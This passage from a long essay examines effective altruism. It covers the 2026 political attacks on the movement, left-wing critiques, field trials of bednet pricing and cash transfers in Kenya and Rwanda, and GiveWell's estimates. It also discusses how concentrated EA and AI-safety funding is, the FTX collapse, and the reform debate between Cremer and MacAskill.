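The Trump administration also attacked EA in the same week as Sankar's essay. The Defense Department printed its "Americanism" slogan over a picture of President Trump saluting and pledged that the United States "will NEVER be an effective-altruist country". The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the philosophy "defective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, included organisations linked to EA in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he accuses of seeking regulation that would handicap the United States against its competitors.

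Trump called fears about AI a hoax. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he described people who warn about AI and object to data centres as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", and said they were working for people who did not have the country's interests at heart. In his view, the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A critic of vanguards might object to that remedy, because it also depends on one person's superior judgement.

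The following week, a memo by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House began to circulate there, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser also named Dario Amodei among the people who built the network. Amodei has distanced himself from EA, as has his sister Daniela, who told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Curi and Caputo also found critics outside Trump's circle, including a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

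Most of the memo's complaints are about whom effective altruists care for. A donor who helps foreigners or shrimp may have priorities that few Americans share, but she isn't planning an economy. Sacks comes closer to a charge of central planning because he objects to regulation. Only Sankar offers a theory of how a small group might claim the right to rule, which may be why his essay is more substantial than the posts.

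### The replies

Singer at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. In his longer reply, published in Spanish, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. He noted that Michael never explained what was dystopian about a movement that encourages altruism. He accused the memo's author of seeking out his most controversial statements on unrelated ethical questions without showing that they had influenced EA, and of exaggerating his importance to the movement. He added that the administration's cuts to foreign aid had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths, while donors to charities recommended by GiveWell were saving lives.

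This is a strong answer to the memo, but the number of lives saved doesn't settle who should decide about AI. On that, Singer complains that Trump put his own opinion above that of recognised experts, as he had on climate change. This is unlikely to persuade Sankar, who disputes this deference to experts. Singer makes a better reply in the same article when he cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. A group that asks for what most people already want is not imposing its will on them. Lenin also claimed to speak for the majority, but he did not accept the result when the majority voted for someone else.

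Other defenders disputed the picture of a united movement. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, told AFP at an EA conference in New York that EA is based on values that people can interpret differently. The Economist's editorial calls the charge that effective altruists are undemocratic, dangerous and cultish "too crude", though it agrees that effective altruists reach some odd conclusions. Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that some critics of the administration regard the whole campaign as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

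### The left's charge that effective altruism changes too little

Critics on the left attacked EA long before Trump did, and they were not pleased to have him as an ally. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argues that the movement's excesses are "far worse" than the doomerism Trump complains about. Sankar thinks effective altruists are revolutionaries, whereas critics on the left tend to think they protect the existing order.

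The New Republic describes EA, especially in its longtermist form, as a "moral permission structure" for the very rich. On this view, if a fortune can buy a better future, making it is a good deed and living in luxury is a forgivable step along the way. The magazine's example is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the movement's best-known donors before he went to prison for fraud. It grants that this isn't true of everyone in EA and that its humbler members often fund worthy projects.

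The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) has developed the criticism at greater length. She describes how a modestly funded group in Oxford, concerned with poverty and factory farms, grew into a set of organisations that directed more than $400 million a year and had pledges in the tens of billions. She and others object that EA does not try to change the institutions of capitalism. Effective altruists ask what the next dollar can achieve in the world as it is, so they may pay for bednets year after year without asking why some families are too poor to buy them.

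In a later text, Crary (2026) traces longtermism to Silicon Valley, although people usually describe it as a late offshoot of EA. She argues that it encourages people to play down the harms and environmental damage that large AI companies cause now, and quotes Elon Musk's remark that his businesses "are philanthropy". Part of this argument has become harder to maintain, because by 2026 people with ties to EA were among those asking the same companies to slow down, and the companies' political allies were furious with them. Crary could answer that a campaign about extinction still draws attention away from data centres and low-paid workers. That is a claim about the public's attention, and the White House's anger is not evidence for or against it.

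The principles of EA allow for changing institutions. Under them, an effective altruist should campaign for a new trade law if doing so would help more people than distributing bed nets. Some members do similar work, such as campaigning against factory farming. Crary's criticism is stronger as a description of the movement's habits than of its principles. Evaluators can measure the effect of a bed net much more easily than the effect of a labour movement, and a movement that relies on billionaires may be reluctant to investigate whether billionaires should exist.

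*Why not socialism?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues from inside the movement that effective altruists' own premises favour looking at socialist alternatives. The argument for looking can be fairly modest. Economic institutions affect billions of people, which matters a great deal to anyone who counts everyone's welfare equally. If some alternative has even a small chance of doing much better, research on it could be worth the cost. Effective altruists reason similarly when they fund work on unlikely catastrophes.

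The obvious objection is that the Soviet Union and Maoist China both had famines that killed millions, so a small chance of a better system has to be weighed against some chance of a terrible one. Effective altruists could also object that socialism is hardly neglected, since parties, unions and universities have argued about it for well over a century, and that a donor has little hope of changing a whole economy. They would struggle to tell whether their money had made any difference.

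People who also give to AI safety can't easily make the last of these objections, because success there is just as hard to observe. The historical objection is strongest against a sudden change imposed by a single party, and much weaker against a study of worker-owned firms or a trial in one city. Socialism also doesn't have to involve central planning. In Lange's scheme consumers chose what to buy, and in a cooperative the workers own the business but still have to sell what they make. The socialist on LessWrong in 2013 complained that effective altruists planned too much.

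## What field experiments show about donors' and recipients' knowledge

If Hayek was right that distant planners lack local knowledge, poor families should often spend money better than a donor could spend it for them, and prices should direct goods to the people who value them most. Economists have run field experiments in Kenya and Rwanda that bear on both predictions, although they designed them to answer other questions. They wanted to know whether clinics should charge for bednets, what cash does to a local economy, and whether a nutrition programme did more good than giving people the same amount in cash.

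### Whether a price finds the people who need a net

Some aid organisations sold bednets cheaply instead of giving them away. They argued that even a small price would screen out people who would leave a net in its bag or fish with it. This resembles Hayek's reasoning, since a woman who pays for a net reveals something about her plans that clinic staff could not easily find out.

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested the argument at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. They randomly set the price each clinic charged pregnant women for an insecticide-treated net. Five clinics gave nets away, five charged 10 Kenyan shillings ($0.15), three charged 20 shillings and three charged 40 ($0.60). Four comparison clinics offered no nets. Even the highest price covered only a tenth of the cost. The researchers surveyed 545 women at the clinics and later made unannounced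 visits to 226 who had taken a net home.

Nearly every woman took a net when it was free, but only about 40% bought one at 40 shillings. Those who paid 40 shillings were about 10 percentage points more likely to be using their nets than women who got one free, while those who paid 10 shillings were about 12 points less likely. Chance could easily explain both differences. Few women bought at the top price, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect on use. The difference in use among all the women is much clearer. At the free clinics, 65% ended up using a net from the trial, compared with 15% at the clinics that charged 40 shillings.

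Charging a price did not target the women in most need either. Cohen and Dupas tested women's blood for anaemia, a common sign of repeated malaria, and found that buyers were no sicker than women at the comparison clinics. Buyers at 40 shillings were more likely to be literate, to wear shoes and to own animals. This comparison included only 28 such buyers, but it suggests that wealth partly determined who bought at that price.

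A second experiment tested whether paying makes people value a net more. Some women who had already put their money on the counter drew an envelope that might reduce the price, sometimes to nothing. Those who still had to pay were no more likely to use the net than those who got it free, although this sample was small too.

A follower of Hayek could reply that a woman who won't pay 60 cents may have a better use for the money. This remains possible because the trial didn't offer women a choice between a net and its value in cash. Cohen and Dupas thought it more likely that many women valued the nets but had no cash or credit, since women who got free nets used them about as much as buyers did.

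Treated nets kill mosquitoes, so they also protect the neighbours of the people who use them. An earlier trial nearby found that households within 300 metres of villages with nets benefited as much as households in those villages. Bednets are therefore partly a public good. Even a woman with plenty of money would have no reason to pay for the protection her net gives her neighbours, so the price a family will pay understates the net's value.

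Cohen and Dupas estimated the lives saved under nine sets of assumptions about how nets work. Free nets saved the most children under all nine. They also cost the least per life saved in five of them, while charging was somewhat cheaper per life in the other four. J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?*, a summary from a network of economists who run such trials, credits this and similar research with helping to persuade policymakers to reduce fees for preventive health products.

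The result may not hold for unfamiliar products, because Kenyans had seen years of advertising for nets. The researchers also didn't record sales at local shops, so the trial doesn't show whether free nets drive out private sellers.

### What families did with $1,000

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied GiveDirectly's grants of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money. They also varied how many villages in each area received it, to measure the effects on people who got nothing.

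*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same economists, gives more detail on the programme. Households in the chosen villages qualified if they had a thatched roof, a rough sign of poverty. They received three payments over eight months, totalling about three-quarters of such a household's annual spending. An average of a year and a half after the programme started, they were spending 13% more than similar households elsewhere and owned 26% more assets.

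Recipients spent most of the money locally, and firms' profits and other households' incomes also rose. Prices increased by only about 0.2%. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar of cash added about $2.50 to the local economy.

These gains fit Hayek's argument, because no donor chose which shops would grow or whom they would hire. Recipients don't seem to have wasted the money either. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* finds no credible evidence that the transfers increase spending on alcohol or cigarettes. But the comparison villages received nothing, so the trial can't show that families spent $1,000 better than a good charity would have. Egger and colleagues disclosed that one of the economists, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board without pay.

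For the follow-up, Walker and colleagues collected records of more than 100,000 births in the same area. They estimated that the transfers reduced deaths before the age of one by 48% in recipient households, or about 19 per 1,000 births. The rate in control villages was about 40 per 1,000. They found no overall effect on infant deaths in households that didn't receive cash. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

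The mothers' behaviour suggests why more infants survived. Women in recipient households worked about 24 fewer hours a week in late pregnancy and just after birth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. A donor might have thought to pay for a hospital bed, but probably not for a few months' rest from farm work. Infant deaths fell most in the households whose later spending rose least, so a donor who judged the transfers only by surveys of household spending would have overlooked the families they helped most.

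Researchers can also use these results to improve on a simple gift of cash. Deaths fell most when a family was receiving payments in the month of the birth, and hardly at all when the money came before the pregnancy. Families apparently saved little of it for the birth. Donors may therefore save more children by sending money late in pregnancy than at an arbitrary time. A mother could hardly discover this, or the benefit of a bednet, from her own experience.

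This finding about timing is less certain than the overall fall in deaths. Walker and colleagues had planned a different analysis, which implied that cash increased deaths at every stage of pregnancy. That result contradicted their main finding, so they decided the method was biased and replaced it. Their explanation is plausible, but a new trial would be more convincing.

### Cash against a programme of equal cost

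A more direct way to compare donors' and recipients' choices is to give one group a programme and another group its cost in cash. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2024), in *Cash Versus Kind*, did this in Rwanda with a nutrition programme funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The programme covered nutrition, clean water, sanitation and hygiene, and it also helped families save and gave them assets.

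The trial ran in 248 villages from August 2016 to September 2017, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Cash Benchmarking Brief* (2018). Some villages got the programme, some got cash that cost about the same, some got a larger amount of cash, and the rest got nothing during the study. Researchers can't know exactly what a programme will cost per household until it is over, so McIntosh and Zeitlin gave different households different amounts. They used the differences to estimate the effect of cash that cost exactly as much as the programme.

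The equal-cost transfer came to $124 per household. Within a year, neither it nor the programme had improved the main measures of children's health. McIntosh and Zeitlin reported in a 2018 draft that the cash raised families' consumption significantly more than the programme did, while the programme raised their savings, one of its direct aims. A transfer costing $517 raised consumption substantially, but the trial had no equally expensive programme to compare it with.

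Recipients did better than USAID at using the money to increase what families consumed, but $124 was apparently not enough for either to make children much healthier within a year. McIntosh and Zeitlin also found 70% fewer deaths among young children in families that received cash. Walker and colleagues point out that this result rests on two deaths in one group and 13 in the other, and that it isn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

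The trial supports the critics' suspicion that a carefully designed programme may do no better than giving recipients the money. But effective altruists had not picked USAID's programme as cost-effective, and none of these trials compared bednets with cash of equal cost. GiveWell calculates that comparison using its moral weights.

### Asking families how they weigh lives against income

GiveWell used to set its moral weights mainly by asking its staff. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* recounts that they drew on philosophy, intuition and studies of other populations. In *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), GiveWell noted that very few researchers had asked people in poor countries how they would make these choices, so it paid IDinsight, a research organisation that advises charities and governments, to ask them.

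In 2019, IDinsight surveyed more than 1,800 people with low incomes in four regions of Kenya and Ghana, using several methods to find out how they valued preventing deaths at different ages compared with raising incomes. *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* (Stein and Li, 2021) reports that respondents put more weight on saving lives, relative to cash, than GiveWell had assumed. They also valued preventing a young child's death more highly than preventing an older person's.

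The respondents' answers favoured the life-saving charities that GiveWell already preferred. Critics of planning might have expected poor families to ask for cash and outsiders to insist on health programmes. GiveWell used the results to update its 2019 model, so the recipients' views influenced the weights.

The answers were hard to turn into a single dollar value per life, however. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) reports that about 38% of respondents chose to prevent child deaths however much money the alternative offered, up to $10 million. Suppose the other 62% would accept $40,000, an invented figure, in place of saving one child. An evaluator who counts every refusal as $10 million gets an average of about $3.8 million per life, while one who uses the median answer gets $40,000. Depending on how they treat the refusals, evaluators could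 therefore use the same survey to justify spending almost everything on saving lives or giving a large share as cash.

The survey answers contrast oddly with behavior in the Kenyan clinics, where most women did not pay 60 cents for a net that might save their child. People may answer a question about a community's children differently from how they spend their own money. The women may also have had no money to spend, or not known how much a net reduces the risk. Buying decisions and survey answers can each misrepresent what a poor family wants, so an evaluator can't take weights directly from either.

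GiveWell has been cautious about the survey for reasons like this. It finds the results informative but does not believe they represent people's "true, credible" preferences. It also acknowledges that staff weights depend on a few people and can change when the staff changes. In 2025 it funded IDinsight to review the research and try out methods for a new survey.

### How GiveWell revised its estimate for cash

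In November 2024, GiveWell announced that GiveDirectly's main cash programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had estimated. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) attributes the higher estimate to a new look at the evidence. The Kenyan trial helped change GiveWell's view of how much cash transfers benefit nearby households that don't receive them. In *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), GiveWell still counted the benefits to neighbours as smaller than measured, because it started from a more sceptical view based partly on other research.

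The revision did not change GiveWell's list of top charities or its grants. As of November 2024, GiveWell believed the programmes it was funding were at least twice as cost-effective as cash transfers, even by the new estimate. GiveDirectly (2024) said that GiveWell had directed no funds to its work since 2015 but used cash as a benchmark for judging other charities.

The ranking might change if cash saves as many infants as Walker and colleagues estimate. By their rough calculation, payments to women in the last three months of pregnancy could prevent deaths about as cheaply as several health measures that the World Health Organization recommends. GiveDirectly is testing such payments in Kenya, but it expects its programmes always to cost more per life saved than those of the leading health charities. This concession is notable because GiveDirectly raises money for cash transfers.

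GiveWell took nearly five years to announce a revised estimate after the Kenyan economists released their working paper in December 2019. On its older page about effects beyond the recipients, GiveWell explained that it had not updated the analysis since 2018 because doing so was "very unlikely" to change its recommendations. At that time, it estimated that its marginal grants did at least five times as much good per dollar as cash, and in most cases at least ten times.

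That was a sensible reason to spend staff time elsewhere, but it relied on the estimate that turned out to be wrong. If nothing else changed, a grant that had looked ten times as good as cash would be about three times as good after the revision. One that had looked five times as good would be between 1.25 and 1.7 times as good, a small margin given how uncertain these estimates are. GiveWell may well have been right not to change its grants, but the decision was closer than it had expected.

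This process gives GiveWell some of the corrective feedback that critics say planners lack. After researchers measured what happened to poor families, GiveWell publicly raised its estimate for a charity it was not funding. GiveWell had also recommended a grant that helped pay for the study of infant deaths, whose results could have shown that it was undervaluing cash. A Soviet ministry had much less reason to pay outsiders to investigate whether it had rejected a better plan.

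But the signal is weaker than the one a shop gets when its customers leave. The Kenyan families could not make GiveWell reopen its analysis in 2020. GiveWell decided when to look at the evidence and how much to discount it, and its recommendations did not change even though the estimate for their main benchmark was off by at least threefold. A shop that misjudged its customers that badly would probably have lost money sooner.

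Correcting the mistake also depended on money that GiveWell did not direct. After GiveWell stopped directing funds to GiveDirectly, the charity could continue because other donors disagreed with the ranking or had different aims. Google.org and USAID paid for the transfers in Rwanda. If one authority had controlled all aid and applied GiveWell's ranking strictly, researchers would have had fewer cash programmes to study and less chance of finding the mistake.

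### What these trials leave out

Trials are most useful when researchers can give something to some people but not others and measure the result within a few years, as they can with bednets and cash. Even so, Walker and colleagues needed records of thousands of births to detect a large change in infant deaths, and results from a trial in Kenya may not hold in a country with better hospitals or less malaria.

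Many things people want from aid are also harder to count than deaths or spending. A family may care about dignity, or resent a charity that asks about its roof, and researchers will miss this unless they ask about it in their surveys. People who know they have just received $1,000 may give surveyors overly positive answers. Births and deaths are less open to this bias, which makes the mortality study valuable if its results hold up.

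The trials provide no evidence about AI risk. Researchers can't run a similar trial of whether funding AI safety work prevents catastrophes, because they have no second world without the funding for comparison. They could test smaller claims, such as whether a safety technique makes a particular model behave better, or survey people about how much they would sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction, but a donor couldn't learn from either how much a grant had reduced that risk. GiveWell's willingness to revise its view of cash is therefore weak evidence that donors to AI safety would discover their own mistakes.

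## Who controls the money and the decisions

GiveWell could correct its estimate for cash partly because no single authority controlled all the aid money. Many critics write as if EA had such an authority, and some insiders agree. In a private message to Carla Zoe Cremer, an Oxford student who became a prominent critic of the movement, one insider claimed that about ten people controlled nearly all of EA's resources. Cremer quoted the message in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, a January 2023 Vox essay.

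Grant records are fairly good evidence of who supplies the money but much weaker evidence of who makes the decisions, so insiders' accounts matter more for the latter.

### Shares of the money

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, by a staff member at Giving What We Can (Moore, 2026), has the broadest count. It estimates that EA's donors and grantmakers moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving moved about half of the 2025 total. Donors who followed GiveWell gave about $490 million, or a quarter, not counting Coefficient's grants to GiveWell's charities. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs, moved 9%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, moved less than 2%. Dozens of smaller organisations moved the remaining 14% or so.

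AI safety depends more heavily on Coefficient. The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, and the percentages are rounded.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
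| SFF | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | $100m | 5% |
| All others listed | $32m | 6% | $138m | 7% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share of a market and adding up the results. A market with one firm scores 1, and a market with ten equal firms scores 0.1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. AI safety funding scored about 0.54 in 2025, equivalent to slightly fewer than two equal funders. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, it will score 0.33, equivalent to three.

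EA as a whole also scored about 0.33 in 2025. That score treats GiveWell as one allocator, although its share comes from many people who can each ignore its advice. Counting them separately lowers the score to about 0.26.

Other fields of philanthropy have similar scores. The OECD surveyed foundations that gave to developing countries between 2013 and 2015 and found that the Gates Foundation had supplied about half the money. That share alone gives the field a score of about 0.24. EA therefore looks normal for a field with one very large donor, but AI safety in 2025 was far more concentrated.

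Even so, Coefficient allocates a tiny share of society's resources. The $2 billion that EA moved worldwide in 2025 equaled about a third of 1% of the roughly $590 billion Americans gave to charity in 2024. An AI safety researcher whom Coefficient turns down has a few other funders to try, while a Soviet factory manager had nowhere else to apply if Gosplan refused. Museums and food banks never need to deal with Coefficient.

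All these figures are rough. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money may have been counted twice. Coefficient's public database omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026, and its $1 billion forecast for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first concluded that EA grantmaking had been declining since 2022, then withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied missing figures. One reader added that there is no clear line between EA funders and others, and that the count may leave out many donors to evidence-based charities.

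The records support Zachary Robinson's statement that global health receives more than AI. By Moore's estimate, about half the money moved in 2025 went to global health and about 30% to all catastrophic risks combined. Coefficient itself spent more on catastrophic risks (about 50%) than on global health (35%). If the forecasts for 2026 are right, his statement may soon be out of date.

Counting organisations also makes AI safety funding look more varied than it is. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, became SFF's second donor and agreed to pay $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. He also helped pay for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund modelled on SFF. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety and now also makes grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. Someone who applies to all four organisations might be asking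 for Moskovitz's money each time.

Many people choose grants in AI safety, but a few donors decide how much they can spend. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and around 40 other people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for faster grants. Lightcone Commons lists fifteen evaluators, including Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky. At Coefficient, 43 staff work on the grantmaking teams for AI, and they usually look for projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. Most of the people choosing grants belong to the same small community.

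### New money from AI companies

People who have become rich from AI may soon change these shares. Moore thinks their donations could bring the largest increase in funding that effective giving has seen. Some had connections to the movement before they had money. As a student, Dario Amodei promised to give away 10% of his income. But Moore stresses that nobody knows when the money will arrive, or whether these donors will follow EA principles when they spend it.

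The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is already the second-largest funder in the 2026 forecast. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its programme on AI's dangers. As of November 2026, the foundation had neither published a list of that programme's grants nor invited applications.

Having more donors doesn't guarantee independence. If a hundred donors all hold shares in one AI company, they will all lose money if its share price falls. Older funders have this problem too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic joined him. Some of them may have sold or given away their shares since. But four apparently separate sources of AI safety money once had a stake in the same company, whose safety their grantees might need to criticise.

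Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses contributions from major AI companies and their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity, so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports. The rule doesn't cover the private wealth of donors who work with Coefficient.

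### What the FTX Future Fund cost

The movement suddenly lost one of its largest donors in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. He had launched the FTX Future Fund that February to spend his fortune on AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist causes, and by the end of June it had committed more than $130 million. The fund's staff resigned the same month as the bankruptcy, saying that they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised.

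Some recipients were more exposed than others. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) discloses that Vox's Future Perfect section had accepted $200,000 from his family's foundation for a reporting project and then suspended the project. Other groups faced the risk of having to repay money they had already spent, because lawyers for a bankrupt company can try to recover its earlier gifts. Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed many of EA's main organisations, agreed to return its FTX donations, according to a headline in Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*.

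The movement lost reputation as well as money. Bankman-Fried had been its most famous donor, so people who had never met him shared in the disgrace. According to Khaleej Times, EA grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. Robinson told AFP in November 2026 that the movement was growing again.

Ordinary diversification would have limited some of this damage. A charity with five equal funders can survive losing one by cutting its budget by a fifth, but a charity that loses its only funder closes. The movement survived because Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, still had its money. The FTX collapse is therefore evidence that EA had more than one allocator, but also that relying on a few large ones can do harm.

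The case also shows that concentrated money is a separate risk from concentrated decisions. The Future Fund gave budgets to more than a hundred "regrantors", outsiders who could recommend grants on their own judgement. Hayek might have approved, since they knew of projects that the fund's staff had never heard of. But all their budgets came from the same source, and when it failed, the regranting program collapsed too.

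### Cremer's criticism

Cremer had warned about concentrated power before the collapse. In a 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, she and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that people reasonably disagree about which dangers are worth accepting, so a fair process rather than a small field with a shared view of the future should settle the question. She recalls that some effective altruists urged them not to publish because it might cost their institutions donations. A dozen others thanked her privately, and one of them admitted having been too afraid to raise the subject in public.

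In Vox she blamed the movement's structure, more than longtermism or utilitarianism, for its attachment to Bankman-Fried. She wrote that members relied on good intentions and deferred to senior people, who they assumed had thought everything through. She had nearly joined him herself. In 2018 a senior effective altruist suggested that she trade cryptocurrency for the movement's causes, and she flew to Oxford for a trial at his trading firm. One central figure had picked the candidates, all of them effective altruists.

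Her most striking example is a draft scoring system that circulated at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2019. Staff would have scored conference attendees on their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Attendees could earn points for IQ only if it was above 120, and work on global poverty or climate change scored lower than work on AI or at an EA organisation. One line of the draft equated 13 points with 3 million "aligned dollars", or about $230,000 a point.

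This is close to a single scale of value, one of the four features of planning, because it ranked people's usefulness in one unit. But it was a draft, and its creator told Cremer that the organisation had discarded it. Companies also rank sales leads and job applicants without controlling anyone else's career. The draft is better evidence of which careers some leaders favoured than of any power to impose them.

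Cremer took a list of reforms to William MacAskill in February 2022. The version in *EA Structural Reforms* separates proposals she was fairly sure about from ones that needed more study. She wanted protection for whistleblowers, published lists of funders, and detailed reports of conflicts of interest. She also wanted every EA institution to halve its reliance on EA funders within five years, so that it would have to persuade outsiders that its work was good.

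Her most ambitious proposal was that effective altruists should make funding decisions collectively, also within five years. They would begin with small sums in a safe cause area and compare different methods. In one version, a random sample of effective altruists would review an existing committee's decisions. Every method would include a public discussion and then a vote, with more weight for subject experts. One of the less certain ideas was a "counter foundation" that would pay for investigative journalism and research critical of EA.

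Cremer defended collective decisions by citing evidence that larger and more varied groups tend to choose better. The usual mathematical argument for this assumes that group members make mistakes independently. If 11 independent evaluators each have a 60% chance of judging a grant correctly, a majority vote will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the most senior one, the vote will be right only 60% of the time. Cremer herself said deference was common, so voting might have achieved little until members felt able to disagree.

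Voting probably wouldn't have uncovered the fraud either. Bankman-Fried deceived professional investors who had money at stake, and a random sample of effective altruists would have known less about his accounts than they did and might well have voted to take the money. Cremer's proposals for whistleblowing and disclosure were more relevant, because they would have given anyone who knew something a safer way to report it. She concedes that rules alone aren't enough, since Enron reported its conflicts of interest thoroughly and still evaded the purpose of the rules.

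A common objection is that the money belongs to its donors. Effective altruists can ask Moskovitz to let them vote on his grants, but they have no right to insist. Anyone can call themselves an effective altruist, so a vote on $1 billion would attract people who joined to vote for their own projects. Her experiments with small sums would have avoided most of this trouble, and it is hard to see a good reason not to try them.

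The reforms would have done less for the people grants are supposed to help. A random sample of effective altruists may correct a committee's blind spots, but a Kenyan family would still have no vote. Cremer allowed that some decisions might include people from outside the movement, but on the whole her plan would have added planners without giving the people affected their own way to show what they want.

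### MacAskill's reply and his own proposals

Cremer wrote that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting effective altruists to adopt any of her suggestions. MacAskill told her that the movement's leaders held quite diverse opinions. He gave his own view in a mid-2023 EA Forum post, when he was still a trustee of Effective Ventures. In it he conceded more about concentrated power than EA's defenders usually do.

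He estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied about 70% of the funding for building the movement, so anyone planning a project that cost $1 million a year or more probably needed its support. Effective Ventures housed most of the movement-building work. He named seventeen senior figures, including himself, all of whom had worked at one of those two organisations. About 30 senior people usually met once a year. This is close to what Cremer's correspondent had claimed, although someone who talks regularly to the other sixteen does not necessarily control the money.

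MacAskill thought that "centralised" could mean several things and that EA differed on each:

- **Decision-making power.** Here he put EA in the middle. Funders had great influence, but each organisation set its own strategy.
- **Ownership.** EA was very decentralised, because nobody owned the name or the ideas.
- **Membership.** It was fairly decentralised, because anyone could join and nobody could expel them from the movement as a whole.
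- **Information.** This was also fairly decentralised, since ideas didn't flow only from leaders to members.
- **Culture.** He again put EA in the middle. Some members felt free to act on their own judgement, while others deferred to people of high status or feared acting alone.

He also ranked institutions from most to least centralised, with communist dictatorships such as North Korea first and American startups last. He put EA near many social movements and the less centralised religions, such as Protestantism. The ranking is only his impression, but it helps correct comparisons of EA with the Soviet Union, which would have been at the opposite end from most of the groups he thought EA resembled.

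MacAskill considered arguments that more central control might help stop a dishonest person from damaging everyone else and prevent two groups from doing the same work. He noted, as Hayek's followers do, that charities have no prices to guide them, which he thought weakened the standard economic case for competition among them. But a central EA body would lack a government's power to tax people or enforce its decisions, and this weakened the case for central control. He leaned towards less centralisation, mainly because more would be so hard to achieve. He also worried that the beliefs of a few early thinkers would become fixed, and thought competition would improve the movement's organisations.

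He recommended finding more large donors, reviving regranting and letting projects leave Effective Ventures. He planned to resign from its board and to stop acting as though he were the face of the movement. More tentatively, he suggested renaming CEA and the EA Forum, whose names imply more authority than they have, and perhaps splitting CEA up.

### What changed after 2023

In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that all its projects would become independent and that it would close, which went further than MacAskill had proposed. He had expected about half of the projects to leave within two years. Robinson, who ran Effective Ventures' American branch at the time, later described changes to its governance, finances and operations, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

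Regranting has returned as well. Manifund lets individual regrantors decide which grants to make, and SFF raised the combined budget for its faster grants from $4 million to about $20 million. Reliance on large donors has fallen more slowly. Coefficient's share of all EA funding was about 54% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, by Moore's figures. Coefficient more than doubled the money it moved for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, which reduces its dependence on that couple but makes the other donors' choices more dependent on its staff.

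On other points the movement has changed little or gone backwards. CEA and the EA Forum have kept their names. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, had separated from CEA, and in 2023 MacAskill thought the separation had gone well. CEA has since taken EA Funds over again. In August 2026 EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, many to individuals. A new fund replaced it, and some of the old fund's managers moved to Lightcone Commons.

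Cremer's proposals have fared worse, at least as she wrote them. After the FTX collapse, *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows*, a post on the EA Forum, expressed surprise that so few people were discussing them. It called several, such as whistleblower protection, obviously worth adopting, but said democratic funding would be more complicated. When Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared her essay on the forum, a reader found some very legitimate concerns in it and hoped for action instead of more talk.

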